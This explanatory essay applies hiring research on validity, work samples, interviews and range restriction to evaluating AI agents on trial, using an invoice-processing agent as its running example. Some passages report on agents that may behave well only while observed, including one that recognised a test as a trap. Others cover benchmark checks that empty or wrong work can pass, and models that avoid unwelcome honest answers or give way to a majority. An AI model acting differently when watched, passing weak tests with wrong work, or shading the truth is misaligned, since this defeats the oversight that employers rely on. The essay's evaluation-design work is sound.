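# What personnel selection research predicts about evaluating AI agents through trial employment

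## What hiring research measures, and what it means to put an AI agent on trial

Trial employment of an AI agent is a limited period of real work, under review, after which an organisation accepts the agent, restricts it or drops it. Suppose a manufacturer has an agent process its supplier invoices for a month. For each invoice, the agent finds the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived, compares the three line by line, posts the invoice to the ledger if they agree, and reports any discrepancy. A clerk checks the agent's work and finds that it made nine mistakes on 2,000 invoices. The finance director then has to decide whether to give the agent the whole job, give it only part (small invoices from known suppliers, say), or return the work to the clerks.

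Both the task and the situation are plausible. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for agents, includes a small version of the same job, with six invoices and a goods receipt. The receipt changes when the agent first reads it, because the warehouse has rejected some units. In October 2026, Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which an agent pays business invoices without human authentication, according to Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026).

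The director's decision is a forecast of the year that follows the trial month. Employers have long made the same kind of forecast about people, and personnel selection research is the branch of psychology that studies how well tests, interviews and trial periods help them do this. Software vendors already make this comparison. In *Deploying Agents Without Onboarding Them Is A Critical Mistake*, the personnel-software company Workday recommends a probationary period for agents because managers give one to new staff. How useful the comparison is depends on what hiring researchers measured, which is narrower than the everyday words suggest.

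### Predictors, criteria and validity

A predictor is a measure the employer has before deciding, such as an interview score. A criterion is the later outcome the employer wants to forecast, such as a supervisor's rating after a year in the job. For the finance director, the month of invoices is a predictor, even though it may feel like the job itself. The criterion is the agent's work after that month.

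Whether a hiring test appears to work can depend on the criterion, the measure of job performance it is checked against. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) reviewed two factory studies that show this. One tested maintenance mechanics at a food company on four repair jobs, including taking apart and mending a gearbox, and found that those who did well also got better ratings from their supervisors. The other tested sewing-machine operators on tasks almost identical to their daily work and found no relationship between their results and their piece-rate earnings. Perhaps the tests were poor, but Smith suspected that the problem was using earnings as the criterion. An employer who judges an invoice agent by invoices per hour could make the same mistake. This could also do damage, since the fastest agent may be the one that posts doubtful invoices. *Criterion Theory and Development*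 (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), raises the same problem for human hiring, where a predictor that improves one outcome may worsen another.

Researchers can also choose a criterion that makes the predictor look better than it is. Some have checked one job-like test against a longer one and found very high correlations. Smith relays a warning that these correlations may only show that two similar tests agree, and that someone still has to connect either test to the job. The same objection applies to checking one agent benchmark against another. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, applies the hiring researchers' standard to agents and asks whether a benchmark score predicts performance in deployment. Caban cites an audit of ten popular benchmarks that gives reason for doubt. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed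 38% of the airline-booking tasks.

Validity here means the correlation between a predictor and a criterion. Suppose the manufacturer once gave ten applicants for a clerk's job a test of 20 sample invoices, hired all ten regardless of score, and counted their errors over the following year.

| Worker | Test score (out of 20) | Later errors per 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 |
| B | 19 | 14 |
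| C | 18 | 2 |
| D | 17 | 18 |
| E | 16 | 10 |
| F | 15 | 4 |
| G | 14 | 12 |
| H | 13 | 6 |
| I | 12 | 20 |
| J | 11 | 16 |

The average score is 15.5 and the average error count is 11. Each worker's product is their distance from the average score times their distance from the average error count, with fewer errors than average counted as positive. Worker A scored 4.5 points above average on the test and made 3 fewer errors than average on the job, which gives 13.5. Worker D scored 1.5 points above average but made 7 more errors than average, which gives −10.5. The ten products add up to 55. If the scores and error counts had matched perfectly, with the spread in each unchanged, the products would have added up to 165. The correlation is 55 divided by 165, or 0.33, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship and −1 is a perfect reversal.

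The scores are a weak guide to how any one worker will perform. D scored 17 but was one of the worst clerks in the group, while F scored 15 and was one of the best. The scores are still useful across many hires. If the manufacturer had hired only the three top scorers, its clerks would have averaged 8 errors per 1,000 invoices instead of 11.

If every number in the last column were ten times larger, worker A would make 80 errors per 1,000 invoices and worker I would make 200, but the correlation would still be exactly 0.33. It describes how the workers differ from one another and doesn't measure how often any of them fails. Nobody can calculate it for a single candidate. The finance director has one agent and wants to know its failure rate, but much of what hiring research has established is about the related question of how candidates compare.

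### Testing applicants or testing staff

The ten clerks took part in a predictive study, in which the employer tests applicants and measures their performance later, usually after six months or more in the job, according to the *Assessment Glossary* from OPM, the US government's personnel office. In a concurrent study, the employer tests current staff and measures their performance at about the same time. Concurrent studies are more common, as the test publisher SHL notes, partly because employers want evidence for a test before they start hiring with it.

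Current staff differ from applicants because they have already passed some hiring process, they know the work, and their pay doesn't depend on the test. According to OPM, whether a concurrent result can stand in for a predictive one depends on the type of measure and how closely the staff resemble the applicants. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* compares the same assessment and criterion in existing and applicant groups, with samples of 2,942 and 2,880, and reports no significant difference in validity. However, those people were consumers of two financial institutions, not job candidates. The two designs also require different statistical corrections, and Sackett and colleagues, whose work SIOP summarises, argue that researchers who ignored this overstated the validity of many hiring methods.

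Both designs also work for agents. For a predictive study, a company would score several agents before accepting any, put all of them to work whatever their scores, and compare the scores with error counts six months later. For a concurrent study, it would test agents that already have the job. This is quicker, but the data leave out the agents that were rejected. A company that runs a trial, accepts the agent and then stops counting errors has done neither, so it can't find out whether its trials predict performance on the job.

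### The candidate is a configuration

*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) defines agentic AI as systems that pursue a goal for a user or another system by planning and carrying out a series of actions that call on other systems and change their state. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agents in use, sets a practical threshold, requiring write access to a computer and the ability to choose tools. A program that posts an invoice to the ledger meets this threshold, but a chatbot that only explains the invoice does not.

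An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. Engineers call the rest of the agent the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists its parts as tools, the handling of context and memory, reusable skills, planning, permission rules, and policies for what happens when a step fails. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines an agent as a pair of one model and one harness.

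An agent's score can depend heavily on both its model and its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. In an older comparison, from *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a test with a harness made for that test, and 6.7% with a general-purpose one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes a harness whose score rose from 49.0% to 73.2% when a newer model replaced an older one. The same survey finds that elaborate harnesses do not reliably beat simple ones, so an employer can't assume that an extra feature will help.

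The candidate on trial is therefore the whole agent configuration, meaning a model version with its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Unlike a clerk who gets a new computer, an agent that gets e-mail access or a higher payment limit after its trial is, strictly speaking, a different candidate that nobody has tested. Memory makes it harder to say when the candidate has changed, since an agent that stores notes on each supplier has a slightly different configuration on the thirtieth day than on the first.

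### Three forms of trial

In a shadow trial, the agent works on live invoices but its work isn't used. The clerks do the job as before, and someone compares the two sets of results. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes this as real inputs with the side effects blocked. Medical researchers call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model built to predict a kidney obstruction in infants, which was run on new patients in real time without showing clinicians the predictions. The model's score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is chance. The infants' ages and the mix of left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images came in a different format. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the score recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. That model only made predictions, but an agent also acts, and a shadow trial doesn't show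 how it responds to the results of its actions. In one variant of the *AGIBenchmark* invoice task, the ledger returns "submitted" after the first posting, and the true state appears only in the invoice's status and journal entries. If the posting is blocked, the employer can't find out whether the agent would have checked them.

In a reviewed trial, the agent does real work and a person approves it before it takes effect. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support system of this type, in which the model proposes actions, staff accept or correct them, and a person can still handle the step that closes a case. At the technology company Zup, developers choose how long the review lasts. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that they tend to begin by confirming every file edit and command,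 then let the agent run more freely as their confidence grows. Their growing confidence does not necessarily mean that the agent has become more reliable. The results of a reviewed trial also combine the work of the agent and the reviewer, so an employer who wants to judge the agent has to keep its uncorrected proposals.

In a limited-permission trial, the agent acts on its own within set boundaries. The Visa pilot is an example. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the agent completes payments only on invoices the buyer has already approved. Mistakes in such a trial affect suppliers and bank accounts, though the boundaries limit the damage. The boundaries also limit what the trial can show, because a month of small invoices is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with large ones.

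*The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) arranges similar patterns in order of increasing autonomy. Agents may at first only read and draft, then prepare work for approval, and finally handle standard cases alone while passing every deviation to a person. This order is sensibly cautious, but the proposal is conceptual and includes no field data.

### What the finance director wants to know

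At the end of the month, an evaluator can easily confuse three questions: whether the agent can do the work, how often it fails, and whether it behaved well only because it was on trial.

The easiest question to answer is whether the agent can do the work. Testing it on a few dozen varied invoices, including some awkward ones, mostly answers it.

An employer can estimate how often an agent fails by counting its mistakes. Nine mistakes in 2,000 invoices is a rate of 0.45%, though this is an estimate, not a guarantee. The employer also needs to know whether anyone can tell in advance which cases will go wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent gave a verdict with a stated confidence, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate alone,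 at 72.8% and 72.5%. For agent and clinicians together to reach 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other. An employer who looked only at accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two, and might have chosen the system that needs about a third more review.

More counting of the same kind won't settle whether the good conduct was for show, because an agent that always works carefully and one that does so only while a reviewer is looking would leave the same clean record. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers planted a file with the same name as a standard Python component, so that a careless agent would run the wrong code. One agent remarked that the task looked like "a benchmark testing whether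 agent can resist" a trap. The remark is evidence that the model recognised the test, but it doesn't establish that the model would have behaved worse without one.

Hiring an AI agent differs from hiring a person in some obvious ways. A company that accepts an agent can run hundreds of identical copies the same afternoon, all with the same faults. It also has fewer candidates to choose from. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a fairly broad comparison, covers 11 models and four harnesses, while a hiring study may have hundreds of applicants. And the company can replace an agent during its work in a way it couldn't replace a clerk. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team that updated its agents while they were working by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually shifting traffic to the new ones.

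## Screening before the trial: what work samples and interviews predict

Checking an agent's work for a month takes up clerks' time, so an employer can't give every candidate a trial. If the finance director has eight agent configurations to choose from but only enough clerks to supervise two trials, screening has to eliminate six first.

Employers usually screen human candidates with tests and interviews. In a work sample, the candidate performs selected tasks from the job under standard conditions, as the ten clerks did with their 20 invoices. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer decides what to ask as the conversation develops.

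### How well each method forecasts performance

For more than twenty years, the usual source for figures on how well hiring methods predict job performance was Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), which summarised 85 years of research on 19 methods. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared those figures with their own recalculation from 2022, in which most were lower.

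| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation across settings | One setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |
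| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.07 |

These are operational validities, meaning that the researchers corrected the raw correlations for unreliable measures of job performance. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise in their ratings limits how strongly any test can correlate with them. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the rating's reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.26 becomes 0.26 ÷ √0.60, or about 0.34. Where they thought it justified, the researchers also corrected for range restriction, which occurs when the people studied have a narrower spread of scores than all candidates.

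Structured interviews predict job performance best on average, but how well they predict it varies widely between settings. The middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66, and at the bottom of that range a structured interview predicts no better than an average unstructured one. Sackett and colleagues suspect that this is partly because some employers design their interviews carefully while others take shortcuts, and partly because studies differ in what they count as job performance, often without documenting it. Schmidt and Hunter had believed that real variation between settings was small, perhaps zero, because most studies had only 40 to 70 employees and their results would differ by chance alone. The revised figures don't support that for interviews. Work samples vary much less, so a cautious employer might reasonably prefer one even though structured interviews have a higher average.

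### Why the work sample figure fell

The figure for work samples fell from 0.54 to 0.33 because the later estimate uses newer and better data. Neither figure is corrected for range restriction, and Schmidt and Hunter note that they couldn't correct the 0.54. Several of the other figures fell because Sackett and colleagues dropped range restriction corrections that they consider unjustified, a decision some researchers dispute.

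Those data come from *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth, Bobko and McFarland, 2005), which re-examined the studies cited in earlier reviews and applied stricter rules. Participants had to be real applicants or current staff, and the outcome had to be job performance. The test had to make people do the tasks, which ruled out written tests of job knowledge and tests in which people describe what they would do. Group discussions counted only if the study documented a link to the job. The person who rated job performance could not also have scored or supervised the test. Each correlation had to be independent of the others and concern the work sample alone rather than a mixture of tests.

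Much of the older literature breaks these rules. The 1984 review that produced the 0.54 left no record of the studies it used. An influential 1974 review counted knowledge tests and situational judgement tests (multiple-choice questions about what to do in a work dilemma) as work samples. Some early researchers compared only the top third of workers with the bottom third, which inflates a correlation. For example, if the manufacturer drops the four middle scorers, D to G, from its ten clerks, the correlation between test scores and later errors rises from 0.33 to 0.50.

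Under the stricter rules, the average observed validity was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable performance measures. Studies published up to 1982 averaged 0.31 before correction and later ones 0.25, so even the older studies that met the rules averaged well below 0.54. Validity differed little between supervisors' ratings and objective measures, or between soldiers and civilians, and it showed no clear trend with job complexity.

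However, only one of the review's correlations came from a study of job applicants. The 0.33 therefore mainly describes current staff, but employers use it to make decisions about applicants.

Roth and colleagues also looked separately at six correlations that broke the rule about raters, because the people judging performance knew the test scores or had given the test themselves. These correlations averaged 0.69. Psychologists call this problem criterion contamination, because knowledge of how someone did on the test has influenced the performance ratings the test is meant to predict. A supervisor who watched a mechanic repair a gearbox well in a test may well remember it at the annual review. The gap between 0.69 and 0.26 is very large, but it isn't a precise measure of the bias, because six correlations are few and some of them concern success in training rather than on the job.

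### What a validity of 0.33 is worth

Suppose half of all candidates would succeed in the job, and the employer takes the half with the highest test scores. Choosing by lottery would give a success rate of 50%. With a test of validity *r*, the rate among those chosen is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

with the angle in radians. The formula assumes that scores and later performance follow a bivariate normal distribution. Roughly, this means that both have a bell-shaped spread and that performance rises in a straight line with the score, with equal scatter all along the line.

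The formula comes from plotting each candidate's score horizontally and the part of their performance that the score can't predict vertically, both in standard deviations from the average. The two quantities are independent, so the points form a round cloud, and any wedge drawn from its centre holds a share of candidates equal to the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. The candidates the employer chooses fill the right half of the cloud, and those who would succeed fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle that shrinks as *r* rises. The two halves overlap in a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Dividing this angle by 2π gives the share of all candidates who are both chosen and successful, and doubling that share gives the success rate among the chosen half.

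| Validity | Success rate among those chosen |
|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 50% |
| 0.19 (unstructured interview) | 56% |
| 0.33 (work sample, revised) | 61% |
| 0.42 (structured interview, revised) | 64% |
| 0.54 (work sample, 1998) | 68% |

An employer who uses a work sample to pick 50 people out of 100 can therefore expect about 30 good hires, compared with 25 from picking at random. The 1998 figure would have predicted 34.

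Schmidt and Hunter estimate the money a selection test gains an employer by multiplying the test's validity, the average standardised score of those hired, and the standard deviation of the value a worker produces in a year. They put that standard deviation at no less than 40% of salary, which is at least $16,000 for a $40,000 job. If scores follow a bell curve and the employer hires the top half of candidates, those hired score on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. A work sample with a validity of 0.33 then adds 0.33 × 0.8 × $16,000, or about $4,200 per hire per year. If all candidates would perform equally well, even a very good test would add nothing. A finance director choosing among eight agent configurations that run on the same model, with minor differences in their instructions, may be close to that situation.

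Employers can also combine predictors, and the revision lowered validity estimates less for combinations than for single predictors. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common predictors, from single predictors up to all five. The average was 0.51 with the old figures and 0.47 with the new ones.

These calculations apply only loosely to agents. Eight configurations are too few to form a bell curve, and if they run on two or three models, their scores may well fall into clumps. The share of candidates who would succeed also matters a great deal. If only one of the eight is good enough, even a perfect test that keeps the top four will keep three bad ones. A company that hires 50 clerks can expect roughly average results because its good and bad choices offset each other, but if it runs 50 copies of one agent, a bad choice affects all 50.

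### Job-specific tests and general ones

The best predictors in the revised figures are specific to a job. Mental ability tests, which Schmidt and Hunter had treated as central to hiring, now rank lower. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer review of 113 studies from this century that lowers the estimate for these tests again, from 0.31 to 0.23.

The usual explanation distinguishes a sample of behaviour from a sign of an underlying trait. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) traces this distinction to a 1968 article by Wernimont and Campbell, who argued that the best predictor of future performance is past performance of the same kind. An employer who uses a reasoning test to predict invoice work has to assume that the test measures reasoning well and that the job depends mostly on reasoning. A test made of invoices relies less on such assumptions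 because it is a small piece of the job.

The same argument applies by analogy to a model's general benchmark score, but the figures for people can't show how large the advantage would be for agents. Still, general ability tests are the best known predictor of how well people learn in training, and a company that doesn't yet know which jobs it will give an agent might sensibly start with a general score.

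Schmidt and Hunter warn that work samples suit only applicants who already know the job. An agent's equivalent of job knowledge is its instructions, so the test should cover the whole configuration. The manufacturer would learn about as much from testing a bare model without the company's rules on part deliveries as from testing an untrained clerk.

### Building a work sample for an agent

A good work sample starts with a job analysis. Someone sits with the clerks, lists what they do with invoices in an ordinary month, and notes how often each kind of case occurs and what a mistake costs. They then turn that list into tasks with a scoring key. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-page record for describing such tests, which works equally well as a plan for making one. It has four fields, filled in here for the invoice job.

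| Field | Question | Answer for the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | What kind of work is this? | Checking invoices against orders and receipts, and keeping the ledger |
| Tested setting | What does the agent start with? | A copy of the ledger, the orders, the warehouse records, the company's rules, and the permissions it would have at work |
| Required work product | What does the next person need? | Correct ledger entries, and a report on each discrepancy that gives the line and the amount |
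| Evaluated result | What does the scoring check? | Every posted amount against its source, and every report against a list of planted discrepancies |

The test cases shouldn't just be a random sample of last month's invoices. If 95% of invoices match their orders, an agent that posts everything unread will score 95%. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) calculate how much information a test loses to such a shortcut. They study people who take tests with an AI assistant and may just paste in its answer, but the same mathematics applies here. If the shortcut passes an item with probability *c* and the candidate passes with probability *P*, the item keeps only a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of its information about the candidate. An agent that catches 90% of discrepancies handles 99.5% of random invoices correctly, compared with 95% for the shortcut,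 so each invoice keeps less than a twentieth of its information. The manufacturer would learn much more from a test in which half the invoices contain discrepancies. The other half should be clean because an agent that flags every invoice as suspicious is also useless.

The test also needs many tasks. Peh and colleagues note that on human performance tests, success on one task only weakly predicts success on another. Suppose the scores on any two invoice tasks correlate at 0.2 across candidates. A standard formula gives the reliability of a test with *k* such tasks as 0.2*k* ÷ (1 + 0.2(*k* − 1)). One task has a reliability of 0.2, ten tasks 0.71 and forty tasks 0.91. Forty tasks would take a person a long and expensive day, but an agent can do them in about an hour.

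An average score can also hide a disqualifying mistake. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many students with high overall marks had missed steps essential to patient safety, and some licensing exams now fail a candidate for certain errors regardless of their other marks. For the invoice agent, paying for goods that the warehouse has rejected could be such an error.

### Tests that wrong work can pass

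A work sample is only as good as its scoring. Hua and colleagues audited all 25 public tasks in one part of APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work. These tasks require the agent to connect business systems, for instance by copying records from one to another. In 12 tasks, the automatic tests compare all the content that should have come from the source system with that source. They check some of this content in ten tasks and none in three. An agent could therefore deliver wrong data in 13 of the 25 tasks and still pass every test.

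In one task, the agent has to upload a list of users to online storage. The researchers wrote three bad solutions: one uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row of the list, and one uploaded the right users with scrambled e-mail addresses. All three passed all six tests, but adding one check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list caught them all. In another task, where the agent has to archive support tickets, a script that never opened the ticket system and uploaded a file with no tickets passed all 14 tests.

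The researchers judged most of the 25 tasks by reading the test code and ran bad solutions on only two. Two researchers coded the tasks independently, agreed on 21, and settled the other four against written definitions. The audit shows that wrong work could pass, but not that any agent's high score came from wrong work. It also found that 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks ask for a single record or value, while 11 of the other 13 ask for a collection of records. A month of ledger entries is such a collection, and a test that only confirms that each invoice has an entry would miss every wrong amount.

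Before any candidate takes the test, an employer can look for gaps in its scoring by submitting deliberately bad work, such as an empty ledger, a ledger with every amount doubled, or a set of reports copied from last month. If any of these passes, the scoring needs another check.

### When the same model marks the test and the job

Some parts of the work, such as the clarity of a discrepancy report, have no simple right answer, and companies often have a language model grade them because it is cheap. Suppose the manufacturer has a model grade the reports in the work sample, and later has the same model grade the accepted agent's reports each week. The two sets of scores will probably agree well. Some of that agreement may be criterion contamination of the kind Roth and colleagues found, since a model that overrates long, neatly formatted reports will give the same agents higher scores both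 times.

A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the true quality of agents' reports in the test correlates at 0.26 with their quality on the job. Suppose also that the grader's taste for a certain style is unrelated to quality, identical on both occasions, and accounts for half as much variance in the grades as quality does. The correlation between the two sets of grades is then (0.26 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.51. The correlation nearly doubles, but the test predicts the quality of reports on the job no better than before.

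Model graders judge style differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models and had both people and a panel of three models rate their style. The human and panel ratings agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.51. For wordiness, the panel's ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with only 0.44 for the human ratings.

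Using a different model as the second grader would help less than it seems, because models can share a bias. Contreras also gave the 25 models a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On one trait, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, their answers correlated at 0.53 with the ratings from the panel of model graders but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. No panel member had rated models from its own company. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because it rests on 25 models and a single borderline significance test. If the result holds, checking that several model graders agree wouldn't reveal a shared bias.

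Invoice work offers better criteria than a grader's opinion, such as suppliers' complaints about underpayment and duplicate payments found by auditors. When the manufacturer needs a judgement, it can ask a clerk who hasn't seen the trial results. If there are too many reports for clerks to grade and it has to use a model, it should first compare the model's grades with those of several clerks on the same reports. Peh and colleagues recommend treating an automated grader as another rater and checking how closely it agrees with people and how severely it grades.

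### What an interview with a model can measure

An employer probably learns less from interviewing an agent than from interviewing a person, even though structured interviews top the revised table. Interviewers often ask people about past conduct ("tell me about a time when"), and the answer draws on something the candidate did. A newly configured agent has no previous job to recall, and if an agent does have a history, the employer can read the logs. If asked how it handles a disputed invoice, the agent produces a plausible answer that may not be based on anything it has done.

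Such questions can still measure knowledge. For example, an interviewer could ask the agent how many units to pay for when the order and the invoice both list 100 but the warehouse received 80. A set of such questions is a job knowledge test, which has a respectable validity of 0.40 for people. When the job is answering customers' questions, an interview is practically a work sample.

Researchers who study models' conduct borrow the distinction between stated and revealed preferences from economics. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a model's stated preferences as the principles it gives in reply to general questions, and its revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete situations. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models gave stable descriptions of their own personality, but these did not consistently predict what the models did in behavioural tasks. The mismatch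 may have arisen because psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people.

Contreras ruled out this explanation by writing 300 items about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times. The answers were very consistent but barely predicted behaviour. Across five traits, the average correlation between a model's description of itself and human ratings of its behaviour was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness. For caution, which an employer of an invoice agent would care about most, the correlation was −0.14, even though the human raters judged caution more reliably than any other trait. Ranking candidates by how careful they say they are would therefore work about as well as ranking them at random. Correlations across only 25 models are imprecise, but the confidence interval for the average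 ends at 0.18.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found something similar in the advice that models give. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time in everyday dilemmas that divided people. In another scenario, a user had five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. Grok 4 advised booking it, while all ten people asked preferred to wait. The study tested what models advise, not how they act, and it made them commit to one option, which may have produced bolder advice than users normally get.

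The most useful study for an interviewer is Kocielnik, Han and colleagues' *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), because it found conditions under which what a model says about itself does predict what it does. The researchers questioned 11 models, then gave them tasks that tested risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, bias, and sycophancy (here, giving way to a majority). They repeated this under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts for each model, to see whether it showed more of a quality in the runs where it claimed more of it. Broad personality questions predicted nothing, but questions about the specific behaviour did much better. When these questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across the tasks other than bias, close to the 0.47 that psychologists find between people's intentions and their actions.

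When the researchers moved the task to a separate conversation, most of this link disappeared. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Pooled over all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link. The models' statements about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between conversations, but their behaviour changed. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that a model's earlier answers had influenced its behaviour while they were still in its context.

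A hiring interview and the work that follows it are separate conversations, so the weaker results apply. The manufacturer could keep the interview transcript in the agent's context, and the agent might then act more as it said it would. But the transcript would then function as an instruction, and the manufacturer would have to test the agent with the transcript in its context.

These studies used questionnaires with fixed answers or a scale. A skilled interviewer who follows up on vague replies might do better. How the researcher asks does affect the measured gap between what models say and what they do, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues. But there is seldom a good reason to rely on an agent's answers. Employers ask people hypothetical questions partly because they can't stage every situation for every applicant. For an agent, staging a situation takes little more work than asking about it.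 The manufacturer can change a receipt halfway through the job and see what the agent does.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had twenty models from ten companies choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. An invoice agent sometimes has to report that a manager's favourite supplier has overcharged, so its work sample should include an overcharged invoice from such a supplier.

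## How range restriction distorts validity in hiring and in agent testing

To find out whether a work sample predicts job performance, an employer has to compare people's scores with how well they later do the job. But it usually has performance data only for the people it hired, which tends to make a good test look weaker than it is.

### Why the correlation shrinks

Among the manufacturer's ten clerks, test scores and later errors correlated at 0.33. The manufacturer could calculate this because it had hired all ten. If it had hired only the top five scorers, A to E, the correlation would have been 0.21, even though the test and each clerk's errors would have been the same. The manufacturer would not have seen the error rates of clerks I and J, who are the best evidence that the test works because they had the lowest scores and made 20 and 16 errors per 1,000 invoices.

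A clerk's errors depend on skill, but also on luck, awkward suppliers and other things. When scores run from 11 to 20, clerks differ enough in skill that you can see the effect in their errors. When scores run only from 16 to 20, clerks differ less in skill, but luck and awkward suppliers affect their errors as much as before, so the effect of skill is harder to see.

Range restriction also happens after hiring. Clerks who fail probation leave, and very good ones may be promoted before anyone has counted a year of their errors. Likewise, if the manufacturer drops every agent that makes more than ten mistakes in its trial month, it can later compare only agents that made ten or fewer.

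### Correcting for direct restriction

The simplest case is an employer that hired strictly by test score, which psychologists call direct restriction. The correlation among all candidates is then approximately

r_c = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²),

where r is the correlation among those hired and U is the candidates' standard deviation on the test divided by that of those hired. Suppose the correlation among those hired is 0.25, and the standard deviations are 10 for candidates and 6 for those hired. U is 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67. The top of the fraction is 0.25 × 1.67 = 0.417. Under the root is 1 − 0.0625 + 0.1736 = 1.111, whose root is 1.054. The corrected correlation is 0.417 ÷ 1.054, or about 0.40.

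Like the success-rate formula for work samples, this one assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter. Hiring by score then changes only the spread of scores, not the slope of the line or the scatter around it. Let b be the slope, e the standard deviation of the scatter, and s the standard deviation of scores among those hired. Among those hired, r/√(1 − r²) = bs/e. The same relation holds among all candidates, but the standard deviation of their scores is Us, so r_c/√(1 − r_c²) is U times as large. Solving for r_c gives the formula.

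If the line flattens out at the top, so that a clerk who scores 20 is no better than one who scores 17, the formula will give the wrong answer. It is also unreliable when the sample is very small. For the top five clerks, U is 2.87 ÷ 1.41, or 2.03, and the formula raises 0.21 to 0.40, above the true 0.33.

If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and the employer hires the top half, the standard deviation among those hired is about 6. Hiring only the top tenth would reduce it to about 4.

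### Correcting for an unreliable criterion

The analyst corrects separately for noise in the performance measure by dividing the correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability, as with the work sample figure. With a reliability of 0.60, a correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

Sackett and colleagues advise making this correction before the one for range restriction. The reliability estimate usually comes from hired staff, who differ less in performance than all candidates would, so noise makes up more of the differences between them. The estimate should therefore be used to correct the correlation among those same staff. In the example, this raises the correlation from 0.25 to 0.32, and correcting for range restriction with U at 1.67 then raises it to 0.49. The reverse order gives 0.51.

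Reliability for ratings should be measured by agreement between two supervisors, because the main source of error is one supervisor's personal view. Sackett and colleagues cite averages of 0.46 for managers' jobs and 0.61 for other jobs. Lower reliability produces a larger correction, so an analyst who picks the lower of two estimates to be careful ends up with a higher estimate of validity.

Counts and timings are noisy too. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues describe, items scanned per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four weeks combined. An invoice agent's error count can be much noisier, because errors are rare. Suppose agents average ten mistakes a month and their true monthly averages vary with a standard deviation of three. The variance in one month's counts is then about ten from chance and nine from real differences between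 agents. The reliability of one month's count is 9 ÷ 19, or 0.47, about the same as a rating of a manager. Three months of data would raise it to 0.73.

### When the employer hired on something else

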